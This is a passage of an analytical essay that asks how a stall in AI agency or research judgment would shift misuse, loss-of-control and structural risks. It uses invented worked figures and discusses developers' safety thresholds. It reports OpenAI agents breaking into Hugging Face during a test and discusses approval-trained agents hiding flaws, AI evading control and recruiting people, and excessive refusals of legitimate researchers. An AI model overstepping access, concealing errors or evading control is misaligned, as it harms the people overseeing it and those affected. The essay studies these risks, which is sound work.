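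Mistakes in that last task could be severe. Suppose five safety tests would each miss a misaligned system 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But if a shared flaw made every test fail in 10% of cases, the chance of missing the system would be at least 10%, more than 300 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to spot in research done by AI agents, because agents trained for human approval may learn to produce work whose flaws people overlook. This could happen even if the agents didn't intend any sabotage.

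During a research stall, AI could therefore do more to improve its other abilities than to help with alignment. Bowkis and colleagues note that research on AI's abilities usually gets clear feedback from benchmarks. Suppose that AI does research with checkable results ten times as fast as people and doesn't speed up the rest. If 80% of research on AI's abilities is checkable, that research will go about 3.6 times as fast overall. If only 40% of alignment research is checkable, it will go about 1.6 times as fast overall.

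Suppose that, at the ordinary pace, a dangerous system is ten years away and making it safe would take eight years of alignment research. With the stall, the dangerous system would arrive in about 2.8 years, after only 4.4 years' worth of alignment research. Without the stall, AI might do both kinds of research ten times as fast. The dangerous system would then arrive in one year, but after ten years' worth of alignment research, which is enough to make it safe.

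This comparison assumes that the AI's alignment research would be correct. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the ten years' worth of research might contain a fatal error that nobody could see. Under a research stall, people would still make the hardest judgments themselves. They would make mistakes too, but would be less likely to rely on arguments they couldn't follow. The stall would therefore help most if AI's judgment about safety would otherwise have been persuasive but wrong, and do the most harm if that judgment would have been good.

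Researchers could reduce this problem by making more alignment research checkable. Chen and colleagues suggest building tools that turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. In the invented example, raising the checkable share of alignment research from 40% to 80% would let it keep pace with research on AI's abilities, provided the new tests measured what people cared about.

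## Structural harm when AI assists people but cannot replace them

Structural harm can come from tools that do exactly what their users want, so it doesn't require AI that can work alone for long. If long-horizon agency or research judgment stalled, people would keep more of their economic importance. They would still make the important decisions, but with help from increasingly persuasive systems.

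### Why the last tasks become the bottleneck

When AI does part of a job very cheaply, the rest of the job limits what anyone can produce. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that economists name this idea after O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, one badly done step can ruin a whole product.

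Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to jobs. A job has n tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. A worker divides h hours equally among the tasks and does each at quality a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If the employer automates k of the tasks with machines of quality θ, the worker can spread the same hours over the n − k tasks that remain. As Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains, output rises only if the machines are good enough. The condition is

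θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k) > (a × h/n)^n

Suppose a worker does ten tasks, each at quality 1, and output is the product of the ten qualities. If AI takes over five of the tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five, which doubles their quality and multiplies output by 2⁵, or 32. Output would rise even if the AI did its five tasks just over half as well as the worker did. The example exaggerates the gain, since spending twice as long on a task rarely makes the result twice as good, but it shows how automating part of a job can raise the worker's wage. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the tasks AI could affect, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another.

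The model also allows for sudden change, because an employer may find it worthwhile to automate several tasks only if it can automate them together. In a comment on Imas's article, a reader suggests that workers could become more and more valuable until AI can do their last task, and then lose their jobs almost overnight. A stall before that point would keep workers valuable, but if it ended without warning, many could lose their jobs at about the same time.

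Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In a simple version of their model, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is below 1, so every task is essential. If every task but one had infinite output, Y would equal the output of that one task.

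Jones and Tonetti also estimate that about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. An AI that got better only at its existing strengths would have a similarly limited effect. The estimate is preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to identify when machines took over each task, a measurement they call "heroic".

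In their simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive by around 2060, but only once machines take over the last tasks that depend on people. A lasting stall in an essential ability would prevent this. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI company leaders to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

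AI could still cause a large one-time rise in output. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula above gives the same figure if σ is 0.2 and the people AI replaces do nothing else. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the case where labour and capital move to the tasks that AI can't do. In that case, with the same σ and half of all tasks automated, output would be about 2.4 times as high, a rise of 138%. The size of the rise therefore depends on whether people can do the remaining work well, such as whether an accountant can become a competent electrician.

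### Whether cheaper work means fewer jobs

A job that still needs people may need far fewer of them. Suppose a product takes ten equal tasks, AI does nine of them at almost no cost, and the price falls to match. Each unit then needs a tenth of the labour and sells for a tenth of the price. How many more units people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If e is constant, sales are multiplied by 10^e and total demand for labour by 10^(e − 1).

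| Price elasticity | Labour needed if AI does five of ten tasks | Labour needed if AI does nine of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

If AI did all ten tasks, the product would need no labour, however strongly demand responded to price. A stall prevents that, but two-thirds of the workers still lose their jobs when demand responds weakly.

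The calculation assumes that competition forces companies to pass on their savings. A company with no real competitors might leave its price unchanged. It would then sell no more than before, need only a tenth of the labour and keep most of the savings. The calculation also assumes that wages stay fixed. If people who could do the tenth task were scarce, their pay would rise, and the price would fall by less.

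Jobs that consist of one main task are especially vulnerable to automation. Imas points out that a long-haul truck driver mostly drives, whereas a management consultant does research, analyses data, prepares presentations and persuades clients. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The employer can save whole salaries if that is the only task people still do, but has to keep the workers if 19 others remain. Jones (2026) similarly contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more.

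An agency stall would probably protect work with many linked steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI tends to take over runs of adjacent steps, and that people use it less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered. In a ten-step job, a person takes over once if AI can do the first five steps, but five times if it can do only every other step. An agent that couldn't work reliably for long would leave people with more of these handovers, so employers would save less by using it.

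### Evidence from programming and young workers

Programming already shows signs of such a bottleneck. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, drawing on records of when they used AI. Developers made 40% more code submissions with autocomplete, 140% more when they added interactive agents, and 180% more when they also added autonomous agents. But the 180% increase came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

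Developers therefore made more than twice as many submissions per release as before. Some of the extra code may have gone into abandoned projects, and some developers may have submitted their work in smaller pieces. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of just 0.25. They compared developers who adopted the tools with similar developers, which removes some differences between the groups but perhaps not all.

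App marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but people didn't use apps more overall. That bottleneck may have little to do with AI's abilities, because better agents could write more apps but wouldn't give people more time to use them.

The evidence on young workers conflicts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI (those where it could do much of the work), while employment of more experienced workers in those occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

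Both findings could be right, because employers can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of current employees, and an average across all ages could hide losses among the youngest workers. Alternatively, part of the American decline could have another cause, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both studies also predate the AI agents of 2026.

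If the American pattern is real and continues, a stall could make its long-term effects worse. Many people learn professional judgment by doing simpler work first. If AI does that work, each company can save money by hiring fewer beginners and recruiting experienced staff from its competitors. But if every company does this, too few people will gain the experience they all need. Continued progress might eventually let AI do the missing experts' work, but in a stall the shortage would arrive while AI still couldn't.

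Workers who keep their jobs may also find them less rewarding. Gans (2026) argues in *Replaceable but Employed* that automation can reduce the value of work before it eliminates jobs. In his model, a developer may profit from publicly demonstrating a machine because the demonstration makes the human alternative less meaningful. A stall could leave people employed for decades but aware that a machine can do most of what they once took pride in.

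### Advice from AI

Toner suggests that persistent jaggedness could mean a long period of "centaurs", teams in which a person makes up for the AI's weaknesses. People might keep many positions of power while relying more and more on AI for advice. She offers this tentatively and asks whether that reliance would systematically change their decisions.

Such teams might last even without a stall. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration (2026)* treats automation as a matter of degree, because AI can do part of a task and leave the rest to a person. If the last improvement in accuracy cost more than a person's help, an employer would have a reason to keep the person. A stall would make that arrangement much more secure, because employers couldn't get the missing ability at any price.

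Good advice can make an institution's decisions worse if everyone gets it from the same source. Suppose a committee of nine officials votes on a decision, and each official has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose all nine follow the same AI adviser, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each official is now more accurate, but the committee is wrong five times as often. This is a structural harm because no official has done anything unreasonable.

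Officials could reduce the problem by consulting different models, but only if the models make different mistakes. They could also write down their own opinions before asking an AI. Both precautions take effort, and an official who always follows the best available adviser may look better than colleagues who don't. If AI remained poor at judging questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, its advice would be least reliable on many of the decisions that committees exist to make.

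### Persuasion without an agent

*Persuasion Tools* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that AI could do lasting damage without general intelligence or any ability to act by itself. Political movements, companies and governments could use increasingly powerful AI tools to spread their views and keep their followers loyal. Each group might gain by using them, but society could become worse at reasoning about shared problems. Kokotajlo worried that this decline might take away people's chance to steer AI even before very capable systems existed.

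An agency stall barely weakens this argument, because people supply the aims and the organisation. It could also increase the incentive to persuade. Changing a minister's mind would remain one of the best ways to gain influence over a ministry that people still ran, whereas someone who wanted to control a ministry that AI could run by itself might try to take control of the AI instead.

The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence that AI is persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders, most of the effect of a single political conversation had faded by the follow-up. However, an adviser that someone consults every day might keep renewing its influence. Rival groups might also cancel out some of each other's efforts and so gain few converts, but the public could still come to distrust everything it heard.

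### Getting what is easy to measure

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure that begins with AI doing what people ask. Machine learning works best when it has a measure of success to improve, but many things that people value are hard to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are. If AI gets much better at lowering the count, it may do so partly by discouraging people from reporting crimes. It is also easier to measure whether AI has persuaded someone than whether it has helped them find the truth.

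Christiano feared that society would get better at pursuing such measures while losing its ability to correct them. Companies could report rising profits and governments could report satisfied citizens, even as these reports became less accurate. People would object at first, but AI would also get better at producing reassuring explanations.

A stall in research judgment could strengthen this mechanism. AI would keep improving at tasks that developers can check quickly, but would fall further behind at tasks that need judgment. Organisations would have a growing incentive to concentrate on work that AI can do and measure. A university, for example, might publish far more papers while putting less effort into choosing which questions to study.

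People have dealt with bad measures before. Managers change targets when employees exploit them, and auditors check figures against the facts. People could continue to do this if they kept responsibility for important decisions, but they would need information that doesn't come only from the systems they are judging. A police chief who relied on an AI summary of the crime figures might not notice that crime had become harder to report, but could find this out by talking to residents.

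### Who gains power

If AI multiplied everyone's work by the same amount, people's relative positions wouldn't change. Power shifts when some have better access to AI or can use it more effectively. Toner expects organisations that can redesign their work around AI to gain an advantage, especially new ones with few established habits. That could weaken some of the people now in charge.

Those who are already powerful would have other advantages too. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak warns that unequal access to computing could turn into unequal political power. In one of his scenarios, computing is scarce and AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Under an agency stall, agents would still need supervision, so the best-placed organisations would be those with plenty of experienced staff as well as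 computing. A research stall would favour companies and states that already employed the best scientists.

Rulers and executives have always needed people to carry out their orders, which gives those people a chance to refuse. Barak worries about AI systems that would not leak information, resign or report wrongdoing if a government told them to pursue its opponents. AI could weaken the protection that human refusal provides without replacing everyone, so a stall that left AI unable to run such an operation alone would not necessarily preserve that protection.

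Suppose an unlawful surveillance programme needs 10,000 officials, but only 1,000 of the 10,000 available are willing to take part. The other 9,000 can stop the programme by refusing. If AI does nine-tenths of the work, the 1,000 willing officials are enough. Any of them could still change their mind or talk to a journalist, and full automation would remove that protection. A stall short of full automation therefore reduces the worst danger, but much of the concentration of power can happen before the stall.

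Competition between states could also become more dangerous even if AI agency does not improve. Tracking another state's missile submarines, an example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, requires better data analysis, which neither stall would prevent. Barak thinks that if the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, the most likely cause will be several problems at once. In his illustration, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the government to restrict new models, and secret programmes in the United States and China make each country more afraid of the other until one is tempted to strike first.

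Several steps in that story need only limited AI, but the last depends on one side gaining a large, temporary advantage from AI and robotics. A broad stall would make such an advantage less likely, but an uneven stall might not if the advantage came from an ability that was still improving, such as finding flaws in an opponent's software.

An economy with bottlenecks is also vulnerable to attack. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one essential link can do great harm. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. That is misuse, but the damage would depend on how many businesses relied on the same system. Companies adopting AI could increase the danger if most of them chose the same few suppliers.

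### Gradual disempowerment when institutions still need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have tended to serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do people's jobs better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Institutions that kept people in important roles might lose to competitors that replaced them.

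Losses in one area could make the others worse. If machines produced most of the wealth, their owners could spend more on politics. Governments that no longer relied on workers' income taxes could pay less attention to voters. AI could also create more of the culture that shapes what people believe and want, and so whether they object to these changes. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could eventually become irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

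A lasting stall would undermine the central premise, because institutions would still need people for some essential tasks. People with scarce abilities could refuse to work or demand better terms. By contrast, *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a model in which automation eventually brings explosive economic growth but stagnant wages. People in that economy could have very little bargaining power.

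But institutions might need only a small minority of people. If AI did 90% of a country's work and demand didn't grow, a tenth of the present workforce could be enough. Those workers might gain influence while everyone else lost some. Some governments that get most of their money from oil already have little reason to listen to taxpayers. A government that taxed a few AI companies and a small class of experts could be in a similar position.

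The cultural part of the argument also holds, because AI doesn't need long-horizon agency to write popular stories, recommend what people read or keep them company. People can also keep their formal roles while losing the ability to perform them independently. Grey and Segerie use the term "enfeeblement" for one form of this, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. A judge who approves AI-written decisions for twenty years may still have full legal authority but be unable to reach a sound decision without help.

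If it lasted, a stall would therefore make complete and permanent disempowerment much less likely. It would do less to prevent a society in which most people had little influence over a powerful minority. That outcome would probably be easier to reverse, because the minority would still be human and need some cooperation. Democracies also have protections besides the value of labour. Barak argues that an economic underclass couldn't be permanent under a working democracy, because voters would force the government to respond, but he is much less confident that democracy itself will survive.

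### Whether "normal technology" depends on a stall

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are far less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations keep control of it. They distinguish inventing AI methods from turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products, and fast progress in the first doesn't guarantee fast progress in the other two. For nearly 40 years after the first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity figures. Factories had to change their layouts, training and way of organising work before they saw the full benefit.

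Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also described a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

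In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are too old to describe AI use in late 2026, but they show why counting users can be a misleading way to judge how much work has changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor say AI's effects would come slowly even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, so that claim doesn't depend on a stall. If an ability did stall, organisations would still spend years finding uses for the systems they already had, so structural harm could keep growing long after the stall began. Slow change can also be very large. Jones expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

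The claim that people will stay in control depends more on what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine AI far more advanced than today's, with people spending a growing share of their working time controlling it. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. If AI nevertheless became better than people at supervising other AI, companies could save money by removing the human supervisors. People could still keep control through laws and deliberate choices, but they would have to resist strong competitive pressure. If AI's judgment stopped improving before then, human control would be much easier to maintain, because people would still be better at part of the supervision.

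Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its deployment rather than its development, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Adoption may also be uneven. Regulations can slow hospitals' adoption of a new tool without slowing propagandists, and Barak notes that the legislative and judicial branches of the American government have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, which they are supposed to restrain. Even if most of society adopts AI slowly, power could shift quickly towards those who adopt it faster.

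Slow adoption gives institutions time to correct the mistakes they notice. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced new safeguards for financial markets. A generation of professionals who never learned to work without AI would be much harder to notice than a market crash, and training their replacements could take decades.

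## Comparing different stalls and choosing safeguards

A stall in long-horizon agency would reduce the risk of losing control of AI much more than the risk of misuse. The effects of a stall in research judgment are harder to predict, because it would slow both dangerous progress and some safety work. Under either stall, misuse and structural harm could still grow from their present levels.

### The two stalls side by side

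The table compares each stall with a future in which every ability keeps improving, and with the situation in late 2026. The last column gives the confidence in the first comparison. All ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Stall | Risk | Compared with no stall | Compared with late 2026 | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Misuse | Slightly lower | Higher | Attackers can supply the persistence themselves | Fairly high |
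| Agency | Loss of control | Much lower | Uncertain | An AI would have to resist people for months | Moderate |
| Agency | Structural harm | Somewhat lower | Higher | Institutions still need people, but they also keep adopting AI | Moderate |
| Research judgment | Misuse | Lower for novel weapons, little change for known ones | Higher | Experts can supply the judgment, but most amateurs can't | Moderate |
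| Research judgment | Loss of control | Probably lower | Higher | People still choose research directions, but AI may help less with alignment | Low |
| Research judgment | Structural harm | Mixed | Higher | Experts keep their influence, but organisations favour what AI can measure | Low |

Cyberattacks are the main exception to the rating for misuse under an agency stall, because long intrusions depend so heavily on agency.

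The rating for loss of control under an agency stall depends on how well an AI could make up for its weak agency by using many copies of itself or people it had persuaded or paid. The rating also assumes that companies wouldn't respond to the stall by giving their agents much more access. If they did, the risk could rise above its current level.

A research stall could even increase the risk of losing control, if it slowed alignment research more than it slowed work on AI's abilities.

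Structural harm depends heavily on how uneven AI's abilities remain. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that very uneven systems will tend to complement workers, whose skills stay valuable where AI is weak. A system with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then quickly replace many workers.

### A larger share of a smaller risk

Misuse could become a larger share of the total risk without becoming more likely. Suppose that, with no stall, the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 2% from misuse and 6% from loss of control. Suppose also that an agency stall lowers these figures to 1.8% and 0.6%. Misuse then makes up three-quarters of the combined risk instead of a quarter, although it has become slightly less likely.

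If the chance of a misuse catastrophe had been 0.5% before the stall, it would also have more than tripled. Someone could truthfully say that the stall had reduced misuse, that misuse was growing and that it had become the main danger. (Structural harm doesn't fit this sum, because it usually has no single event whose chance can be added to the others.)

A risk's share of the total is also a poor guide to where to spend money. A government should ask how much harm the next million pounds would prevent. If companies already contain their agents well, spending it on more containment may achieve little, while spending it on screening orders for dangerous biological materials might achieve a lot. The best use of the money could be the same with or without a stall.

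### Other attackers and other attempts

In the earlier example of a four-step route to harm, the later AI has a 90% chance of completing each of the knowledge, software and persuasion steps and a 10% chance of completing the sustained execution step. An amateur with this AI succeeds 58% of the time, while the AI alone succeeds 7.3% of the time. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on who is assumed to be involved.

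| Change | Chance before | Chance after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amateur gets the later AI | 0.8% | 58% | 73-fold |
| A skilled person gets the later AI | 27% | 58% | About twofold |
| The AI gets a person to do the execution step | 7.3% | 58% | Eightfold |
| The AI makes 30 attempts instead of one | 7.3% | 90% | 12-fold |

The skilled person starts with chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, so AI has less to add. Suppose 100 amateurs and 10 skilled people each try once. The amateurs would account for about 23% of the expected successes without AI and 91% with it. That would make account monitoring and buyer checks more important, since amateurs may find them harder to evade.

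This result assumes that amateurs can use the AI's advice as well as skilled people can. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is a reason to doubt that assumption. Skilled people are also more likely to notice when the AI is wrong, so they might do better than 58%, and they might attempt something more destructive.

The AI gets the eightfold increase from human help only if someone agrees to help. If each refusal exposed the whole plan, asking for help would be better than working alone only if the chance of agreement was above one in eight. An agency stall would therefore offer more protection where people report suspicious requests.

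The 90% figure assumes that the 30 attempts are independent and that failure has no consequences. If each failure had a 20% chance of leading defenders to block all further attempts, the chance of at least one success would fall from 90% to 28%. Detecting failed attempts can therefore reduce risk substantially, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

Modeling a research stall requires adding a fifth step, such as choosing a design for a novel weapon. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance at each of the original four steps, because agency has kept improving, but only a 10% chance at the fifth. An amateur who is no better at the fifth step would succeed 6.6% of the time with the AI's help, while an expert with a 70% chance at that step would succeed 46% of the time. Without the research stall, the AI would have a 90% chance at the fifth step too, and both would succeed 59% of the time. The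 stall therefore protects far better against the amateur than against the expert.

All these figures are invented. They show which assumptions matter, but they can't tell anyone how likely a real attack is.

### Setting thresholds by ability

A single overall score can hide the difference between a system that is dangerous by itself and one that is dangerous when a person uses it. The later AI in the example has an average score of 0.7, the same as an even system that scores 0.7 at every step. The even system would succeed alone 24% of the time, more than three times as often as the uneven one. But an amateur would succeed only 27% of the time with the even system, compared with 58% with the uneven one. A safety rule based on the average would treat the two systems alike.

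Karnofsky proposes thresholds for particular abilities as part of "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. He reserves these commitments for abilities that need difficult safeguards and could cause enormous damage. As a rough guide, he looks for a real possibility of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

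To keep his list short, Karnofsky leaves out some abilities because another should give early warning of them. Leaving them out is less safe if AI stalls unevenly. For example, AI might stop improving at AI research but keep improving at a kind of chemistry where robots can test each idea quickly. Evaluators should therefore check from time to time that the abilities still improve together.

They should test the limiting ability most often, because the danger could return quickly if that ability started to improve. In the example, raising sustained execution from 0.1 to 0.9 while the other three abilities are at 0.5 would increase the AI's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The same improvement would add 58 points if it came after the others had reached 0.9. A long stall in one ability could therefore end more dangerously than a short one, because the other abilities would have more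 time to improve.

For misuse, evaluators also need to repeat trials of how much AI helps people. A model might already be good enough but limited mainly by its users' inexperience, and users could gain experience without a new model.

### What the developers' safety frameworks do

Leading developers already set thresholds by ability. According to Morris and colleagues, the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all focused on detecting spikes in dangerous abilities. But some thresholds also require the model to work without people, so an agency stall could stop a model from meeting them.

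OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity ability, for example, covers a model that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach this threshold. A model that needed some guidance could still make a skilled hacker much more dangerous, so a framework also needs a threshold for assisted attacks. Karnofsky's list includes one for AI that greatly strengthens a state's existing hacking programme.

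OpenAI has also let this single ability affect its pace of development. In August, before OpenAI had confirmed that Astra met the threshold, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that possibility and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%.

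Other safeguards would be useful under either stall, because they restrict what an agent can do regardless of its aims. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to release, and says the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's framework has two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which a research stall might prevent indefinitely. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and further acceleration is likely. This could happen while people still chose the research directions, so the threshold would remain useful during a research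 stall.

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 dated a day earlier, it had concluded that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. Acting on expectations gives people more time to prepare, but Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

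Meeting the threshold doesn't show that every research ability has improved. METR cautioned that the acceleration it found might be limited to well-specified tasks (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*, 2026). A company that reports a doubling should therefore report separately how well its models perform on messy tasks, including alignment research.

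These frameworks are poorly suited to structural harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and its research on social effects. A harm that builds up across thousands of organisations may never cause any one model to cross a threshold, so governments would have to watch for it with other measures, such as how many beginners companies hire or how many agencies depend on the same AI supplier.

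Crossing a threshold also has to lead to action. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's recent political choices, objects that the third version of the company's policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance of safety (reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Zinner reports that the policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. So even a well-chosen threshold might not slow development if competitors carried on.

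### Using the time before abilities spread

When a leading model gains a dangerous ability, society usually has some time before everyone can use it. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when the ability becomes widely available.

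Toner distinguishes controls on the most advanced models from controls on a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models need huge computing clusters, so governments may be able to track who builds them. A fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, and Toner notes that a task needing such a cluster may run on a gaming computer only a couple of years later. Blocking access forever would require increasingly intrusive surveillance, so she would use the time before access spreads to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes reducing the harm that an ability causes once it has spread to a given extent.

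The preparations don't have to involve AI. Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services to deal with AI-assisted attacks, and planning how the economy would recover from one. She also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She offers these only as examples because she isn't a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Buffers can also be longer if developers delay open releases of the most capable models, or if researchers get better at predicting dangerous abilities.

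Software security shows how a buffer can shrink. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them privately, instead of 90. The company no longer expects such flaws to stay secret for months, because other models are increasingly likely to find them. If a software maker needs 60 days to write a fix, the old deadline would have left a month to spare, but the new one would leave users exposed for a month before the fix was ready. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

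Defenders could lose an advantage if the best models stalled at a task. While those models are improving, defenders can use them against attackers who have only older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. After a stall, cheaper models could eventually match the best ones, and defenders would need other advantages, such as better access to their own systems.

Toner doesn't think adaptation buffers solve loss of control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She also accepts that a buffer could be too short, especially if several threats arrived together or a new technique suddenly improved models that had already spread.

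### Developing defensive AI before it is needed

Toner argues that jaggedness raises the stakes for anyone hoping to use good AI against harmful AI. It might make sense to wait for better models before trying to automate safety research or biological defence if all abilities improved together. But if progress is uneven, the abilities needed for this work could lag, so she would work on improving them now.

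A simple calculation supports her. Suppose a defensive project would take five years at today's pace, and people expect better AI in two years to make the work five times as fast. If they wait and the AI arrives, they will finish in three years. If they start now, they will have done two years of work when it arrives and can finish the rest in about seven months, for a total of 2.6 years. If the AI never arrives, the project takes five years if they start now and seven if they wait.

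Starting early costs more because people do two years of work with slower methods, and some of that work may become obsolete. The case for starting early is strongest for work that AI is likely to remain bad at, such as judging whether a powerful system is safe or maintaining old software that many organisations rely on. It is weaker for work that AI will probably soon do well, such as finding common programming errors.

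Some defensive work is easy to check and has progressed quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was to match or outperform the combined efforts of hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic announced in October that it had met this goal almost three months early, though this is the company's own assessment. Finding weaknesses also doesn't guarantee that people can fix them.

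Developers can also give defensive research earlier access to new models. *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, a Russian-language article from The Geek, reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company won't use it for research on building more powerful ones, but it can use it for safety research. This head start is short, and it would help most if the model were good at safety research, which a research stall makes less likely.

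Toner also expects lasting teamwork between people and AI to favour AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to prevent harm even if a system has bad aims. An agency stall would give developers more time to test these controls on systems that still make mistakes.

### Two ways to misjudge a stall

If people mistake a lag for a stall, they may relax safeguards while the ability is still improving. A company might let its agents run for days without supervision, or release a model's weights because it expects the model to remain harmless. With better measurements, the company could discover the mistake within months, but it couldn't recall the weights, and a successful attack might do permanent damage.

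If people mistake a stall for a lag, they may keep expensive safeguards against an ability that isn't coming soon. Patients might wait longer for useful medical tools, and legitimate researchers might have their requests refused. Governments can remove many of these restrictions once they recognise the error, but recognising it could take two years under the earlier test for a stall, and people wouldn't get back the benefits they had missed.

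Heavy precautions can impose large burdens. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses the control of nuclear weapons as a warning. That control has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Dangerous AI abilities have no equally lasting bottleneck.

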